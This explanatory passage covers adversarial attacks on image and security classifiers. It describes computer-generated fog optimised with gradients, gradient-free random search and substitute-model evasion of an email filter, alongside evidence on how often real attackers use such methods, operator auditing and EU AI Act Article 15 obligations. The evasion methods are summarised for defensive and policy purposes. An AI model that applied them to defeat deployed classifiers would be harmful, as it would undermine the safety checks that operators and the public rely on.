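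Benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to these weaknesses. The best face recognition systems score above 99.8% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of photographs, but Kilany and Mahfouz list pose, lighting, expression, age and covered faces as remaining causes of error. These errors are accidental, but relaxing a system's threshold to tolerate them also makes deliberate impersonation easier.

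Research on satellite and aerial images has the same gap between making a realistic picture and carrying out an attack in the physical world. In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) built adversarial images by adding computer-generated fog to photographs. Their program makes a random pattern by assigning a direction to each corner of a grid and blending smoothly between the corners. It adds together six of these patterns, each half as strong and twice as fine as the one before, to create a cloudy texture. It then blends the fog into the photograph and uses the classifier's gradient to reshape the fog until the label changes.

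With white-box access, the fog produced the chosen wrong class for 97.67% of images in one public dataset and 99.93% in another. When images built against one model were tested on another, the success rate reached 83.74%, and the effect survived image compression. This fits the evidence that coarse, visible changes transfer better than fine ones. However, the fog is digital, and nobody can arrange real fog in an optimised shape, so an attacker would need to alter the image file before classification. Someone with that access could often do damage in simpler ways. The more useful lesson for operators may be that some natural fog could have the same effect, though the study did not measure how often.

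### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Many security practitioners doubt that adversarial attacks matter much. At a July 2022 seminar on the security of machine learning, a survey showed that practitioners often saw no reason to defend against them, and one remark from industry was that "real attackers guess". For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

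They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing sites, fake web pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted, rather than to deliberate evasion, even though the detector faces many attackers.

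Their other argument is about the effort an attack takes. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the early ones block mass attempts, including attacks that rely on many queries. Deep learning matters mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. An attacker has to get past all four and gets no immediate feedback to learn from. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries, as research papers do, therefore leaves out the attacker's time. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that they found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

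*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from supposedly real cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some cases, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. In others, academics had attacked a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would have a reason to. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026), a study of systems that detect network intrusions, repeated that there was still no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one.

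Adversarial attacks on classifiers in use may be more common than the evidence suggests. The 9,000 phishing pages were those on which the detector was uncertain, but a successful adversarial input often produces a confident wrong answer, and such a page would never have reached the experts. An incident database would miss many attacks too, because victims rarely learn why a classifier failed. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this and conclude that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

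Attackers can also work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a search that tries random small changes and keeps the best one, instead of using a gradient to pick promising changes. The search is otherwise the same, so an attacker without gradients needs more attempts. Another option is to attack a substitute model. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) recounts a case in which researchers trained a copy of the email filter of Proofpoint, a security company, and used white-box attacks on the copy to evade the original. The same paper lists a data leak at Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, that could have given a malicious actor the means for an evasion attack. It also describes as real adversarial evasion an incident that was closer to brute force than to optimisation.

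The argument about gradients only partly applies to image classifiers, because an attacker can hold up a handwritten note or place a distracting object in the scene without computing anything. These attacks resemble the simple tricks phishers use. Present evidence suggests that operators will face simple attacks on visible features well before optimised noise. Where the attacker is well funded and the prize is large, that order could change without anyone noticing.

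### What an operator can do

The most useful record an operator can keep of a test is what the attacker could change, what they knew, how many attempts they had and what counted as success. The usual labels for attackers are too vague. Apruzzese and colleagues quote one paper whose "black-box" attacker has no access even to substitute data, and another whose attacker has trained models for the same task. A robust accuracy of 71% against changes of 4/255 is meaningful for faint noise but gives no information about stickers. Success should also be defined for the whole product, such as whether the driver saw the stop sign in time, because the frame averages for traffic signs were wrong by up to 50 percentage points.

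Adversarial training is worth using only if attacks are common or especially harmful. Suppose it lowers clean accuracy by 8.5 points, the average drop on ImageNet, and raises accuracy under attack from 0% to 60%. The robust network makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 12% of all images are adversarial. If an error caused by an attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about one image in 700. Few operators know the true share of attacks on their system, but most can judge whether it is above or below such a threshold.

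Auditing with feature-level and copy/paste attacks, including automated searches such as SNAFUE, can help with both chance errors and simple attacks. No single method reliably led people to the planted flaws, so an operator should use several, and an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that no flaw exists. The operator can then check each suspected feature against their own records. If traffic lights seem to make the classifier label bees as flies, for example, the operator can collect all the logged pictures of bees with traffic lights and count the errors to find how often this happens, which an attack alone cannot show. The audit also needs random patches of the same size as a control.

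Where errors could do serious harm, a second check should use different information from the first. A person, a different sensor, a stored map or a rule about what is physically possible is better than another classifier trained on similar photographs, because adversarial images that fool one classifier often fool the other. The phishing company sent uncertain cases to experts, which works for chance errors. To catch attacks, an operator would also need to send some of the confident answers, especially those that somebody stands to gain from. Limiting how many images one user can submit makes it slower to find an adversarial image by repeated queries, and makes the attempt easier to notice.

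### The legal requirement in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk. High-risk uses listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include safety components in transport infrastructure, AI in robot-assisted surgery and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance). Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life.

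Paragraphs 4 and 5 of the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page match the two risks fairly closely. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise within the system or its surroundings. It requires systems to be as resilient to these as possible and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. Paragraph 5 covers outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", known in the article as adversarial examples or model evasion.

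The article sets no perturbation budget, no minimum robust accuracy and no list of attacks to test. It leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and a gap between the legal terms and those used in machine-learning research. Whatever the eventual standards contain, a provider who states the threat, tests against it and records the result will be better able to argue that its measures were appropriate.

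The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. These dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards appear, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

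Article 15 largely does not apply to two of the systems discussed above. Face verification that only confirms a person's claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks, is not remote identification. Cars fall under separate vehicle-approval laws, which will later adopt requirements corresponding to the Act's. Until they do, Article 15 does not directly oblige a carmaker to test its sign recognition against stickers.
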